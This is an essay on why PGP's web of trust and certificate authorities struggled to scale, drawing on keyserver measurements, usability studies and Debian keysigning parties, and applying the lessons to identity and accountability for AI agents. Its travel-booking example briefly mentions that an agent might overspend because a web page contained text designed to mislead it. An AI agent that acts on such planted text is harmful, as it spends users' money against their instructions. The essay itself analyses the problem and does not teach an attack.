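# Why Decentralized Identity Verification Failed to Scale, and What That Implies for Holding AI Agents Accountable

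## What does it take to verify an identity online?

Verifying an identity online means establishing, over a network, that a message, a website or a piece of software comes from the person or organisation whose name is on it. Since the 1990s, two systems have attempted this with cryptography and without a central registry of identities. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a 1991 encryption program, relied on users to vouch for one another, an arrangement known as the web of trust. Websites instead obtain signed statements from certificate authorities (CAs), organisations whose statements web browsers accept by default. The web of trust never spread far beyond technically minded users. CAs did reach the public, after some serious break-ins, mostly because they stopped promising to know who runs a site.

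The problem has come back with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as purchases or web requests, on someone's behalf. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that when an agent does damage, investigators have to find out which system did it and who had authorized that system. It concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the technical proposals for doing so would work at scale. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed public comments on agent identity in 2026 and observed that identity systems have had many of the same difficulties for decades. If that is right, experience with PGP and the CAs is the closest thing to an advance test of agent credentials.

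### Keys and signatures

Both systems rest on the key pair. A program generates two long, related numbers: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner gives to anyone who wants it. Diffie's *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* describes the gain as separating the ability to encrypt from the ability to decrypt, which older ciphers had kept together. Anyone with the public key can scramble a message so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The procedure also works in reverse. The holder of the private key can produce something that everyone can unscramble but nobody else could have made, so it serves as a signature, though it keeps nothing secret. To sign a file, the owner's software combines the file with the private key to produce a short code. Anyone who has the file, the code and the public key can check that the three match,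 and the check fails if even a comma in the file has changed.

Public-key cryptography was attractive in the 1970s mainly because people no longer had to deliver secret keys to each other. *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem* (Kohnfelder, 1978), an undergraduate thesis at MIT, worked out the difference. With traditional ciphers, every pair of correspondents needs its own secret key, so a group of a thousand people needs 499,500 keys, and somebody has to carry each one safely from one person to another. With public keys, the group needs a thousand key pairs and no couriers.

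### Whose key is it?

A valid signature proves that whoever made it held the matching private key, but not who that was. Anyone can generate a key pair and attach any name to it. As Kohnfelder wrote, "Without other information, the enemy's key is as genuine as any other." The claim that a given public key belongs to a given person, company, domain or agent is called a binding, and computation on the key alone cannot establish it.

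In February 1999, Ben Laurie told several mailing lists that someone had published a PGP key under his name. Laurie used PGP to sign releases of Apache, the web server software, so that people downloading it could check that nobody had tampered with it. He wrote in *Possible Security Problem* (Laurie, 1999) that he had not made the key and did not know who had. Nobody had reported seeing it used, but he thought its purpose was easy to guess, since attackers had recently been planting hostile code in popular programs.

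Suppose the impostor had altered a copy of Apache, signed it with the false key and put it on a download site. A careful administrator would fetch the key labelled "Ben Laurie" and check the signature, and the check would pass because the signature matches that key. The administrator would then install the hostile program with more confidence than if it were unsigned. If people also encrypted email to the false key, an impostor who could intercept their messages could read them.

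Laurie added that it was hard to know that his real key was his, since no well-known people had signed it. He invited people who had seen the key used to sign Apache releases for several years to vouch for it on that basis. He considered this at least as good as having met him at a key-signing party (a gathering where PGP users check each other's identity and sign each other's keys). His argument is reasonable, because an Apache user wants to know that the key belongs to the person who has been making Apache, and a passport does little to show that.

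### Direct trust, mutual vouching, hierarchy

The most obvious remedy is to check the key yourself. A whole public key is too long to read out comfortably, so programs compute a short code from it, called a fingerprint, which is 40 characters long in PGP. If Alice reads her fingerprint to Bob over the telephone and it matches the fingerprint of the key he downloaded, he has the right key, provided he recognises her voice. The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021) describes the general requirement that the comparison travel over a separate channel that the attacker cannot alter. Paper mail or a meeting would also work.

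Direct trust depends on no third party and is hard to improve on for two people who know each other, but it is tedious, and people cut corners. Many PGP users relied on the last eight characters of the fingerprint, the "short ID", and posted those on their social media profiles. Vice's *Wave of Spoofed Encryption Keys Shows Weakness in PGP Implementation* reports that someone generated keys in the names of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and other prominent developers, with the same short IDs as the real keys. Eight hexadecimal characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so a freely available tool could generate keys until one matched. At least some of the fakes came from a 2014 research project meant to expose the weakness. Even users who compared all 40 characters were not entirely safe, because some PGP programs used the short ID internally. In *suspicious key found*, a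 post on the mailing list of GnuPG, a free counterpart of PGP, Andrew sensibly concluded that any decent system must assume forgeries will exist and have another way to tell which keys are valid.

A less careful version of direct trust skips the comparison. The software accepts the key it receives on first contact, stores it, and checks later keys against it. Van Oorschot calls this a gamble, which seems fair. The software can detect later impostors if no attacker is present at first contact, but otherwise it keeps accepting the attacker's key as the right one.

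Mutual vouching divides the work of checking keys among many people. If Bob has checked Carol's key, he can sign it with his own, and Alice, who already has Bob's key and thinks he is careful, can rely on his signature without meeting Carol. PGP built its web of trust from such signatures, with rules for how many are enough. A signature on a stranger's key is useful only to someone who knows the signer, in person or by reputation, because otherwise they can't judge what it is worth. Finney therefore warned, in *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, against picturing the web as a chain of acquaintances that eventually joins any two people. Laurie regretted the lack of well-known names on his key for the same reason.

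Under a hierarchy, everyone relies on an appointed party. The earliest proposal, by Diffie and his colleague Martin Hellman, was a single directory called the Public File. Each user would register once, in person, and anyone who needed a key would ask the directory for it. Kohnfelder objected that people would have to consult the directory constantly, and that whoever broke into it could impersonate any user. He also asked who could reliably run such a directory for all the world's diplomats.

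Kohnfelder removed the need to keep consulting the directory by inventing the certificate, a short signed statement that joins a name to a key. The directory signs a certificate for Carol, who sends it to whomever she likes. Recipients check the signature themselves and need only the key of the issuer, here the directory, in advance. Kohnfelder acknowledged that this did not reduce the danger of a corrupt or compromised issuer, who can sign false certificates as easily as a corrupt directory can give out false keys.

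A certificate authority (CA) is an issuer of this kind. According to van Oorschot, before a CA signs a certificate, it should check that the applicant holds the private key and controls the domain or email address and, for more expensive certificates, that the applicant's real-world name is correct. The CA vouches only for the link between a name and a key, so a swindler can still hold an accurate certificate.

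### In what sense the CAs are decentralized

Perlman's *PKI (Public Key Infrastructure)* sorts such arrangements into monopoly, oligarchy and anarchy. The Public File would have been a monopoly. *Data Protection and Security*, a set of lecture notes from the Turkish university METU, puts web browsers under oligarchy, where the browser accepts a certificate from any of several authorities.

The CA system is decentralized on the issuing side. Many organisations issue certificates, site owners choose among them, and no master registry assigns keys to names. A March 2013 survey that van Oorschot cites counted 683 organisations in 57 countries whose signing certificates browsers would accept.

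Browsers come with a list of accepted CAs, drawn up by the maker of the browser or operating system. A CA that isn't on the list can still issue certificates, but visitors to its customers' sites will see a warning page. Users can in principle edit the list, though van Oorschot notes that browsers support this poorly. PGP has no such gatekeeper because each user acts as their own CA.

Having many issuers also adds less safety than one might expect. In the basic browser design, any CA may issue a certificate for any domain, so a bank that picks its CA carefully is still exposed to the most careless CA on the list. An attacker can choose among several hundred interchangeable issuers, whereas a single registry is one target that everyone can watch.

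### When a binding goes bad

A correct binding can become wrong when a thief copies a private key, an employee leaves, or a company sells its domain. Revocation means declaring a key or certificate invalid before it expires. This is hard because a certificate is only text, and copies of it may be anywhere. Kohnfelder compared the problem to lost credit cards and suggested three remedies: circulate a list of cancelled certificates, put an expiry date on every certificate, or have recipients ask the issuer when something looks suspicious. Van Oorschot's textbook covers later versions of all three.

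No method of revoking a certificate takes effect instantly. After a thief copies the key, the owner has to notice and report the theft, the certificate authority has to cancel the certificate and publish the revocation, and the software of anyone about to rely on the certificate has to receive that update. Faster publication shortens only the last of these steps, not the weeks before the owner notices the theft. Software that checks whether a certificate is still valid may also get no response. It can then block the connection, which irritates users every time a server is down, or allow it. Browsers have commonly allowed it, so an attacker who can block the check can keep using a revoked certificate.

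### What counts as scale

The claim that the web of trust "didn't scale" can mean several things, and three tests make it more exact. Coverage is how many of the people, sites or agents that need a binding have one that others can check. Accuracy is how often the bindings people accept are right, including when somebody is trying to fool them. Repair is how long people keep relying on a binding after it goes wrong.

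A system can do very well on one test and badly on another. Two friends who compare key fingerprints have excellent accuracy and can repair an error with a phone call, but their system covers only two people. A CA that automatically issues a certificate to anyone who controls a domain can cover an enormous number of sites, and its accuracy may also be excellent, but only about control of the domain. Accuracy therefore has to be judged against the claim in the binding, and an issuer can easily improve its accuracy by claiming less.

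### Who is it, what may it do, and who answers for it?

Even a flawless binding provides only authentication, which establishes who a party is. Authorization determines what that party may do. Accountability is the ability to trace an action to a responsible party, establish what was authorized, and impose a consequence or obtain a remedy. Someone logging in to a bank's website mostly needs authentication, but agents need all three.

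Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks who is responsible if her agent books a trip and exceeds her budget. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a week in Lisbon for at most $1,500, and it books one for $2,300. The traveller is the user, the company that runs the booking agent is the operator, and the laboratory that trained the underlying model is the developer. The operator and developer are sometimes the same firm but often separate companies, and the airline that took the money may have no contract with either.

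Authentication would let the airline confirm that the request came from this operator's agent, but currently the airline often cannot confirm this. Agents frequently act in ways that services cannot distinguish from the user's own actions, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. In that case, the airline sees what looks like a customer buying a ticket.

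Even if the airline knows which agent it is dealing with, it still does not know about the $1,500 limit. Flanagan remarks that knowing which software is making a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also verify that an agent has permission to spend $1,500 without learning who gave the permission, which helps protect privacy. It is also unclear what "the agent" refers to, because the operator may be running thousands of copies of the same program, and the copy that took the traveller's instructions may have created a subagent to handle the flights.

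The extra $800 could have several causes. The traveller may have written "around 1,500", the operator's software may never have enforced the limit, the model may have misread a price in another currency, or a web page may have contained text designed to mislead it. A signature on the booking request doesn't show which of these happened. What the user authorised can also be in dispute. South points out that an agent has to interpret a loose sentence, a forwarded email or a photograph of an invoice, whereas older software could more often rely on a click on a "buy" button, which clearly records what the user wanted.

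Official documents have started to separate these questions. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), calls for identifiers that show which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. It divides the work among model developers, agent developers, deployers (the operators in the travel example) and cloud platforms. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a NIST concept paper, lists identification, authentication and authorization separately. It adds auditing and non-repudiation, which means keeping records good enough that a party cannot later deny what it did. The planned project starts with agents inside companies, where one organisation can see both the agents and the systems they use.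 The paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, and the airline's customer is one of these.

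## How did PGP's web of trust work, and how many people could it reach?

Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, built mutual vouching into the program's second version in 1992. The official alternative was Privacy Enhanced Mail, an internet standard for encrypted email in which a hierarchy of certifying authorities decided whose keys were valid. In his manual, *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, Zimmermann granted that a central authority suits a large company or a government department. He thought people outside such institutions should vouch for their friends instead, because this is closer to how they already decide whom to trust and leaves the decision to them.

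He also expected users to collect signatures on their keys from various people, in the hope that any recipient would trust at least one or two of the signers. Over time, he predicted, this would produce "a decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence for all public keys." By 2009 there was enough data to check his prediction about coverage.

### Validity and trust

PGP distinguishes a key's validity from trust in its owner. A key is valid if it belongs to the person named on it. Trust is a judgement about whether that person is careful enough to serve as an introducer, someone whose signatures on other people's keys the user relies on. A user can be certain that a key is her brother's and still doubt that he checks keys carefully before signing them. The software works out validity, but users have to set trust by hand for each person.

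The *Key Management* chapter of GnuPG's handbook lists four levels of trust: unknown, none, marginal and full. A marginally trusted introducer understands what signing a key means and checks keys properly before signing them. Full trust means that the introducer's signature is as good as the user's own. Other people's keys start at "unknown". The settings stay in a private file on the user's computer, because Zimmermann regarded people's opinions of one another as confidential.

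For a user called Alice, GnuPG treats a key as valid if it meets both of these conditions:

- Alice has signed the key herself, or one fully trusted introducer has, or three marginally trusted introducers have. An introducer's signature counts only if the introducer's own key is already valid for Alice.
- The path of signatures from Alice's key to the key in question has at most five steps.

Zimmermann's original default was a little looser, counting two marginal signatures as one full signature. According to GnuPG's *How to change the configuration*, part of the current manual, the defaults are still one full signature, three marginal signatures and a maximum chain depth of five, and users can change all of them.

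To keep the example small, suppose Alice has lowered the path limit from five steps to three and left the other numbers unchanged. She has met Bob, Carol and Dan and signed their keys. The table shows who else has signed which keys, and how much Alice trusts each person as an introducer.

| Owner of key | Who signed it | Alice's trust in the owner | Steps from Alice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
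| Bob | Alice | Full | 1 | Valid |
| Carol | Alice | Marginal | 1 | Valid |
| Dan | Alice | Marginal | 1 | Valid |
| Erin | Bob | Full | 2 | Valid |
| Frank | Carol and Dan | Unknown | 2 | Not valid: one marginal signature short |
| Grace | Erin | Full | 3 | Valid |
| Henry | Grace | Unknown | 4 | Not valid: path too long |

Bob's signature alone is enough to validate Erin's key. Frank's key needs one more signature from someone Alice trusts marginally, so GnuPG marks it "marginally valid". This gives Alice some information about the key, but Frank's signatures can't help validate other keys. Henry's key is signed by someone Alice trusts fully and fails only because it is too far from her in the chain of signatures. It would pass under the default limit of five, but a chain continuing from Henry would break two signatures later.

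Grace's key passes only because Alice set her trust in Erin to "full". Bob's signature showed Alice that the key was Erin's, but not whether Erin checks passports before signing keys. If Alice has never met Erin, the accurate setting is "unknown". Grace's and Henry's keys then both fail, whatever the path limit.

### Trust stops at people you know

This is why Finney warned about chains of acquaintances. A PGP signature vouches for the key owner's identity, not their judgement, and the signer may only have glanced at a stranger's driving licence. Finney imagined a chain running from himself through A, B, C and D to a stranger called Joe. PGP could follow it to Joe only if Finney already knew all four people in between. The chain would still be useful then, because it would show that D's key was genuine, but Finney could never reach beyond the friends of people he already knew, which is two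 hops. He thought this a pity, since well-known research suggested that about half a dozen acquaintances separate any two people chosen at random.

Zimmermann made the restriction on purpose. He wrote that he trusted a friend not to lie, and that this friend was gullible enough to trust the President not to lie. Zimmermann didn't see his friend's trust as a reason to trust the President.

Others who studied the rules came to much the same view of their reach. Abdul-Rahman, in *The PGP Trust Model*, concluded that PGP had no means of passing on trust in introducers, and suspected that the limit on path length was therefore redundant. That goes slightly too far, because the intermediate signatures still authenticate the last introducer's key. David Shaw, a GnuPG developer, defended five steps as a sensible default, but added in *disjunct paths* (2005) that the limit makes no difference to most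 calculations, since most people don't have chains of acquaintances that long. On its wiki, GnuPG warns users to expect "a single level of indirection". It also warns that people who don't keep a list of introducers, which is most people, get no benefit from the web, since their software accepts only the keys they have signed themselves.

Finney's remedy was another kind of signature that would vouch for a person's care in signing keys. People would give it only to close friends, perhaps with a numerical rating. Later versions of PGP added a similar feature, the trust signature, which GnuPG supports by default. Trust signatures allow longer chains, but each link adds another chance of a mistake. If every introducer is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, five in a row will all be right only about 77% of the time.

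Without such a remedy, Finney expected people to collect "huge laundry lists of signatures" and central validators to appear. One called SLED was already starting up, and would sign a key when it received a signed cheque with the owner's name on it. Some users welcomed this. William Stallings wrote in a 1994 post about SLED, included in the *Cyphernomicon*, a compilation of cypherpunk writing, that he did not want to limit his private correspondence to people he knew and trusted and people whose keys they had signed.

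### The 2009 snapshot

Ulrich, Holz and colleagues published the most thorough measurement of the web of trust, *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, in 2011. OpenPGP is the standard that PGP and GnuPG share. The researchers modified the software that runs the keyservers, the public databases to which PGP users upload their keys and the signatures on them, to download everything as of December 2009. They then treated each key as a point and each signature as an arrow from one key to another.

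The snapshot held 2,725,504 keys but only 1,145,337 signatures. The actual web of trust consisted of the 325,410 keys, about 12% of the total, that were valid and had a signature linking them to another key. Most of the rest had no signatures linking them to other keys.

Even inside the web, most keys were poorly connected. The strong set is the largest group of keys in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other, so that any two members could in principle verify each other. It contained 44,952 keys, 14% of the web and about 1.6% of all keys on the servers. Excluding the roughly 570,000 keys that had expired, been revoked or become corrupted raises the share of keys on the servers to only about 2%.

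The web contained about 280,000 keys outside the strong set. These fell into some 240,000 separate groups, so most had no other key with which verification worked in both directions. About 18,000 had one-way chains leading into the strong set, and about 92,000 had one-way chains leading from it. Including the strong set itself, a member could therefore reach about 137,000 keys, or 5% of the snapshot, through chains of any length.

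Joining the strong set required only one exchange of signatures with any member. Few people did even that, so Ulrich and colleagues inferred that most people who had uploaded a key took no active part in the web. Signing was concentrated among enthusiasts, with almost ten signatures per key in the strong set, compared with 2.5 in the web as a whole.

### Inside the strong set

The average distance between two keys in the strong set was 6.07 steps, more than GnuPG's limit of five. By Ulrich and colleagues' figures, three quarters of the set's 45,000 keys could each reach at most 30,500 others within that limit, so about a third of the set or more was out of range for most members. Their conclusion that about 40,000 keys were reachable looks too generous, because the 40,100 they cite is how many keys the best-placed key could reach.

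Shorter chains reached far fewer people. Within three steps, three quarters of the keys could reach at most about 3,300 others, or roughly 7% of the strong set. Finney thought two steps was as far as anyone could really go, and within two steps every key could reach only a small number of others.

Most keys in the strong set also had only one or two signatures, though a few prolific signers pulled the average up to about nine. Marginal trust exists so that several partly reliable introducers can make up for the lack of one reliable one, but the rule requires three of them, so a key with one or two signatures can never satisfy it. Anyone who wanted to use such a key needed to have signed it personally or to trust one of its signers fully.

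Some of the busiest signers were certificate authorities (CAs), which PGP treats as ordinary users who sign many keys. CAs run by the German publisher Heise, the organisation CAcert and the German association DFN-Verein had together signed about 4,200 keys in the strong set. Heise alone had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of them were in the strong set. A signature from Heise made a key easier for others to verify, but the key joined the strong set only if its owner also signed a key in that set.

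The CAs were helpful but not essential. When Ulrich and colleagues deleted all three from the graph, the strong set shrank only to 42,455 keys, and distances hardly changed. They had to remove about 14,000 keys at random to halve the strong set, so the web was small but not fragile. A newcomer's quickest way in was to exchange signatures with a CA, even though the system was meant to work without CAs.

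### What the snapshot leaves out

The 1.6% probably understates how well the web served people who were seriously using PGP. The study could count only published keys, but a company whose staff sign one another's keys may never upload them, and two friends who have compared fingerprints don't need a keyserver. The study also counted keys rather than people. Some users keep separate keys for work and private life, and because the servers never delete anything, they still hold keys that people made once to try out the program.

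The figures for reach, by contrast, are too high, and the error is probably larger. A path in the graph is usable only if the user trusts the introducers along it, and trust settings are private, so the study could give only upper bounds. Nobody knows how many of the 30,500 keys within five steps a typical member could have validated. Someone who fully trusted twenty introducers, each of whom had signed the average nine keys, would gain at most about 180 keys. The real number would be lower, because friends tend to sign the same people's keys. In the strong set, nearly half of the pairs of keys with a neighbour in common were themselves linked by a signature.

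### A design for small circles

Users noticed the problem long before anyone measured it. In February 1995, Will posted *Re: the problem that destroyed PGP* to the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for cryptography enthusiasts, after looking through the latest collection of keys from MIT. Most keys had no signature, or only their owner's. Most of the others had signatures from people with no connection to Will, which made them useless. Will saw disconnected islands rather than a web, and wrote that "the chain of signatures dies very close to me." This was one person's impression, without figures, but the count made almost fifteen years later is consistent with it.

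Even experienced users could reach few people through the web of trust. Greg Rose had adopted PGP early and put a lot of work into the web of trust, but in *reflecting on PGP, keyservers, and the Web of Trust*, Rose (2000) concluded that he could use PGP only with a small group of people he knew personally or through very close mutual friends, as he could have done nearly ten years earlier. He describes trying to rejoin an Australian privacy organisation that accepted credit card details by encrypted email. The organisation's key had two signatures, one from its owner and one from a key that Rose could not find on any of the usual servers. He verified the key by checking its fingerprint in a single phone call. When he then fetched a fresh copy from a keyserver, it had three more signatures, all from people the organisation's manager had never heard of.

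A good defence of PGP is that it was meant for small groups. In *PGP User's Guide, Volume II*, Zimmermann (1994) explained that he had originally designed the program for keeping one's friends' keys, "like a personal rolodex", and that a couple of hundred was a reasonable number. Will conceded that it worked well enough among people who wrote to each other regularly. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* advises beginners to start with one or two other people and reminds them that they needn't communicate securely with everyone they know.

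The snapshot gives this defence some support. Ulrich and colleagues found clusters in the strong set that partly matched real social groups, judging by the email domains on the keys. They concluded that the web was probably quite effective over short distances, especially for people who signed often. Mutual contacts also help users work out which of several John Smiths is the right one, a problem cryptography can't solve.

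Small circles are also hard to infiltrate. An attacker can easily create a thousand false identities and have them all sign a forged key, which is a simple form of Sybil attack. Alice's software will ignore those signatures unless she has marked the signers as introducers, which she has no reason to do for strangers. Marking introducers by hand protects her, but it also limits how many people she can reach. A program that extended trust automatically would have validated many more keys, including some of the attacker's.

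The web of trust was not a bad design for a few hundred friends and colleagues, but its promoters had offered more. Zimmermann subtitled PGP "Public Key Encryption for the Masses", and the volume that compares a keyring to a rolodex opens with a promise of secure communication with people you have never met. For that, Alice needs a friend who has already met the stranger and signed their key. GnuPG advised anyone without such a friend to collect signatures from people outside their own circle, for example at a key-signing party, and acknowledged that the difficulties in building a web were social.

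## Why did people not do the checking that PGP asked of them?

The web of trust relied on unpaid users to check that a key was genuine before using it, and to verify a person's identity before signing that person's key. In laboratory tests, most beginners never got as far as wondering whether a key was genuine. The best evidence about signing comes from Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. Its members understood PGP well, but many still signed keys after little more than a glance at a document.

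### Beginners in the laboratory

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested PGP 5.0, which had a graphical interface and which its makers advertised as accessible to novices. The twelve participants used email regularly, but none could explain how public and private keys differ. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send the candidate's itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. To do this, they had to make a key pair, publish the public key, fetch the colleagues' keys and encrypt the message with them. The experimenters played the colleagues by email and gave hints when something went wrong.

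Only a third of the twelve participants completed the task. Three accidentally sent the secret itinerary unencrypted, and one of them seemed to think that PGP had encrypted it. Eleven worked out how to encrypt something, but seven of them used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read the messages. Another participant generated new key pairs for his colleagues.

Whitten and Tygar attributed part of the problem to what they called the "unmotivated user property". People use computers to send email or browse the web, and security is at best a secondary goal, so they put off learning about it or assume that it is working. The test favored PGP in this respect, because participants were told to use it and had an hour and a half to do so.

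The test was also lenient, because participants could succeed without the harder work of signing other people's keys or judging a key by the signatures on it. Eight participants fetched their colleagues' keys from a public keyserver, and only three of them worried about whether to trust the keys. One of the three was reassured to see that the campaign manager had signed all the keys, but this was circular because the manager's key came from the same server. None of the three used the validity and trust labels that PGP displayed. Whitten and Tygar recommended hiding those labels from beginners, who mostly wanted protection from eavesdroppers and would probably trust any key they found. This would have made PGP easier to use, largely by hiding the web of trust.

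A later test, *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, 2006), did include signing. Four of its six users could not sign a key in PGP 9. They clicked "verify" and did not realise that PGP expected them to verify a key by signing it. Six people is a tiny sample, but the confusion is easy to understand, because in ordinary English verifying something means finding out whether it is true, and signing it comes afterwards.

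Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tested PGP again in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, using Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. They asked ten pairs of friends, all university students, to exchange tax details by encrypted email. Only one pair succeeded, taking the full 45 minutes, and one of the two had already learned about public-key cryptography. In another pair, a participant sent his friend his private key and its password, which would have let anyone who intercepted the message impersonate him. Another participant said that after five minutes of this in real life, "I would have just given up and called."

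### Was the interface to blame?

Garfinkel blamed PGP's certification model rather than the interface that Whitten and Tygar had criticized. A bad interface could explain why PGP 5.0 did poorly, he argued in *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems* (Garfinkel, 2005), but other secure email systems built on public keys shared the same certification model and had failed in much the same way. Before Alice can send Bob an encrypted message, Bob has to create a key and either give it to her directly or find someone to certify it. Garfinkel called this the "Public Key Deadlock". Bob has little reason to do this until somebody wants to write to him, and by then ordinary email is easier for both of them.

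Garfinkel also objected that the 1999 experiment had penalised good judgement. The participants had no fingerprints to compare, could not telephone their colleagues, and did not receive the keys on a disk they could trust. One woman fetched the keys, was afraid to use them, and ran out of time, so she counted as a failure. Garfinkel suggested that she may have been the only participant to act correctly, because a rival campaign could have uploaded those keys. His objection seems right, because the experiment gave participants no sound way to check the keys.

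His alternative was key continuity management, a more developed version of the gamble on first contact described earlier. The software creates keys automatically and warns the user if a correspondent's key changes, and users don't vouch for one another. In his prototype, CoPilot, the first signed message from an address had a yellow border, and later messages with the same key had a green one. The border turned red if the key changed and grey if someone who normally signed sent an unsigned message.

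Garfinkel tested the idea on 43 people with an updated version of the campaign scenario, in which an attacker tried to talk them into sending the schedule to the wrong address. The attacker posed as one colleague using a new key, as another writing from a private email account, and as the campaign manager sending an unsigned message. The coloured borders made participants harder to fool overall, but the attack from the private account still worked well because the software had no earlier key to compare. Several participants wrote back with a question and then mistook the attacker's next message for the answer.

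The 2015 results support Garfinkel's diagnosis, although Ruoti and colleagues asked mainly for better tutorials and explanations. Seven of their ten pairs encrypted a message with the sender's own key, the same mistake that seven of the twelve participants had made sixteen years earlier with quite different software. The problem therefore seems to lie more in the task than in the interface. Key continuity removes most of the task, but it also gives up the purpose of the web of trust, which was to let Alice check whether a key she had never seen before belonged to the person named on it.

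People who know what fingerprints are for don't reliably compare them either. In a survey reported in *Secure Email* (2021), 20% of those who answered the question about PGP fingerprints said they always checked them, 30% did so occasionally, 35% never did, and 15% didn't know. People tend to overreport good habits, so they probably check less often than these figures suggest. The participants complained that comparing fingerprints was difficult and slow.

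*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a study of newer tools for signing software, points out that most earlier usability research dealt with email and messaging, whose users tend to have less technical expertise than software engineers. One could therefore object that the web of trust only needed competent users with a good reason to be careful. Debian's developers were about as close to such users as anyone could hope for. They used their PGP keys to show who had uploaded a piece of software, and one malicious upload could have harmed a great many people.

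### Two hundred passports in two hours

Debian's developers live all over the world, so they did much of their signing at key signing parties during their annual conference, DebConf. The instructions for the 2006 event, Debian's *Debconf6 Keysigning Party* (2006), describe a method designed by Len Sassaman to save time:

1. About two weeks beforehand, participants email their public keys to an organiser, who publishes a numbered list of everyone's names and fingerprints.
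2. At home, each participant checks that their own fingerprint on the list is correct, prints the list, and computes a hash of the file. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
3. At the party, someone reads the hash aloud. If it matches the one that everybody computed, they all have the same list, and nobody has to read out fingerprints one at a time.
4. The participants form two lines facing each other. Each person checks the passport or other government ID of the person opposite, and then the line moves along by one place. This continues until everyone has met everyone else.
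5. Later, each participant signs the keys of the people whose identity they accepted and emails the signed keys to their owners.

The method handles the fingerprints very efficiently, so people only have to compare a face, a name and a document, but they have to do this for every other person in the room.

The keysigning party at DebConf5, in Helsinki in July 2005, was probably the largest ever held. According to Debian's *Keysigning Party @ Debconf5 2005* (2005), it was due to start at nine in the evening. About 200 people took part, which makes 19,900 pairs, or 199 rounds with 100 pairs meeting at once. If the party took two hours, each pair would have about 36 seconds to find each other on the list, examine each other's documents and move along. At two minutes a round, the party would have lasted more than six and a half hours and finished at about half past three in the morning.

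Gunnar Wolf, a Debian member who was there, described the evening in *What defines an identity*. The first few exchanges took perhaps a minute each, with some chat, and then people got tired and sped up. The lighting was not always good. "After two hours, nobody was checking anything anymore," he wrote. They trusted that somebody else would raise the alarm if anything was fishy, and they went home happy with many signatures. Wolf was writing years later, and "nobody" may be an exaggeration, but it is not surprising that people stopped checking carefully by their 150th passport of the night.

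Careful checking also brought little benefit to the person doing it. If Alice examines Bob's passport properly, it mostly benefits strangers who will later rely on her signature, while Alice gets Bob's signature on her own key no matter how carelessly she looks. Debian even gave people a reason to collect signatures in bulk. The 2006 instructions linked to a page that analysed the participants' keys and showed each one who was furthest from them in the web, because swapping signatures with those people shortened the average distance most.

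### The man from the Transnational Republic

At the DebConf6 party in Mexico in May 2006, the developer Martin Krafft showed many participants an identity card from the Transnational Republic, which is not a country. Krafft (2006) told Debian's mailing lists that he had not planned this and only remembered halfway through that he had the card with him. By his account, participants 1 to 102 and 123 to 140 saw it, which would be up to 120 people. He said that only about 10% noticed the card was unofficial and asked about it, and that he showed those people an official document. He also said he had tried the same thing at two earlier events, with much the same result.

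The 10% figure is weak evidence, because Krafft did not report keeping a tally and accepting a card at the party was not the same as signing the key afterwards. Another participant, Javier Fernández-Sanguino Peña, said he had noted which keys he would not sign and had not told their owners. In *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys*, Moritz (2006) reported doing the same with people who showed odd documents, such as a university cafeteria card. The number of signatures Krafft later received would have been a better measure. Krafft replied that this would mislead in the other direction, because many people never sign any keys after a party.

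The case of Steve Langasek, another Debian developer, is more convincing than the percentage. When the argument began, he wrote that the nine in ten who had accepted the card were the ones who deserved to be named and shamed. A few days later, Langasek (2006) reported that he seemed to be one of them. He vaguely remembered an unusual ID, which might have been Krafft's, and others told him that he had not asked for a second document. He blamed tiredness or feeling rushed, and intended to revoke every signature he had made after that party unless he could clearly remember checking the person's ID.

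Krafft said in his defence that the name on the card was his own. He said the Transnational Republic had asked for an official ID before issuing it, and that many of the people who accepted it already knew him. Wolf, for example, had known him for three years. So the experiment quite possibly produced no false binding.

Manoj Srivastava, who had called on everyone to revoke their signatures, answered in *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys* (Srivastava, 2006) that he had no way of knowing whether Krafft's name was real. He imagined a man called Bubba who sells fake IDs to students who want to drink. If he came to a keysigning party with one of Bubba's IDs, Srivastava wrote, he too would swear that Bubba had carefully checked other ID before issuing it. Srivastava was right about the procedure, because checking an ID is useful only if the signer can tell Krafft's card from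 one of Bubba's, and most people in the line evidently could not.

The episode also exposed a weakness in PGP's rule of accepting a key with three marginal signatures, which helps only if the signers make their mistakes independently. Three people who glanced at the same card in the same line could easily make the same mistake, and PGP would still count their signatures as three.

Closer attention would have only partly solved the problem, because the participants came from many countries and had no training in inspecting documents. Junichi Uekawa wrote in the same discussion that most of them did not know what other countries considered official. Someone replied by asking whether he had really thought the Transnational Republic was a country. Apparently some people had, since Krafft (2009) recalled being asked where it was.

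Strict rules could also cause problems for people whose official ID did not show their correct name. A developer called Wookey explained that his passport did not match his key because the British passport office's software could not handle a name without a space. His photo ID in his correct name came from bodies such as an Austrian caving club. Fernández-Sanguino Peña, who had insisted on a letter-by-letter match, replied that this was his rule for strangers and he could be more flexible with people he got to know.

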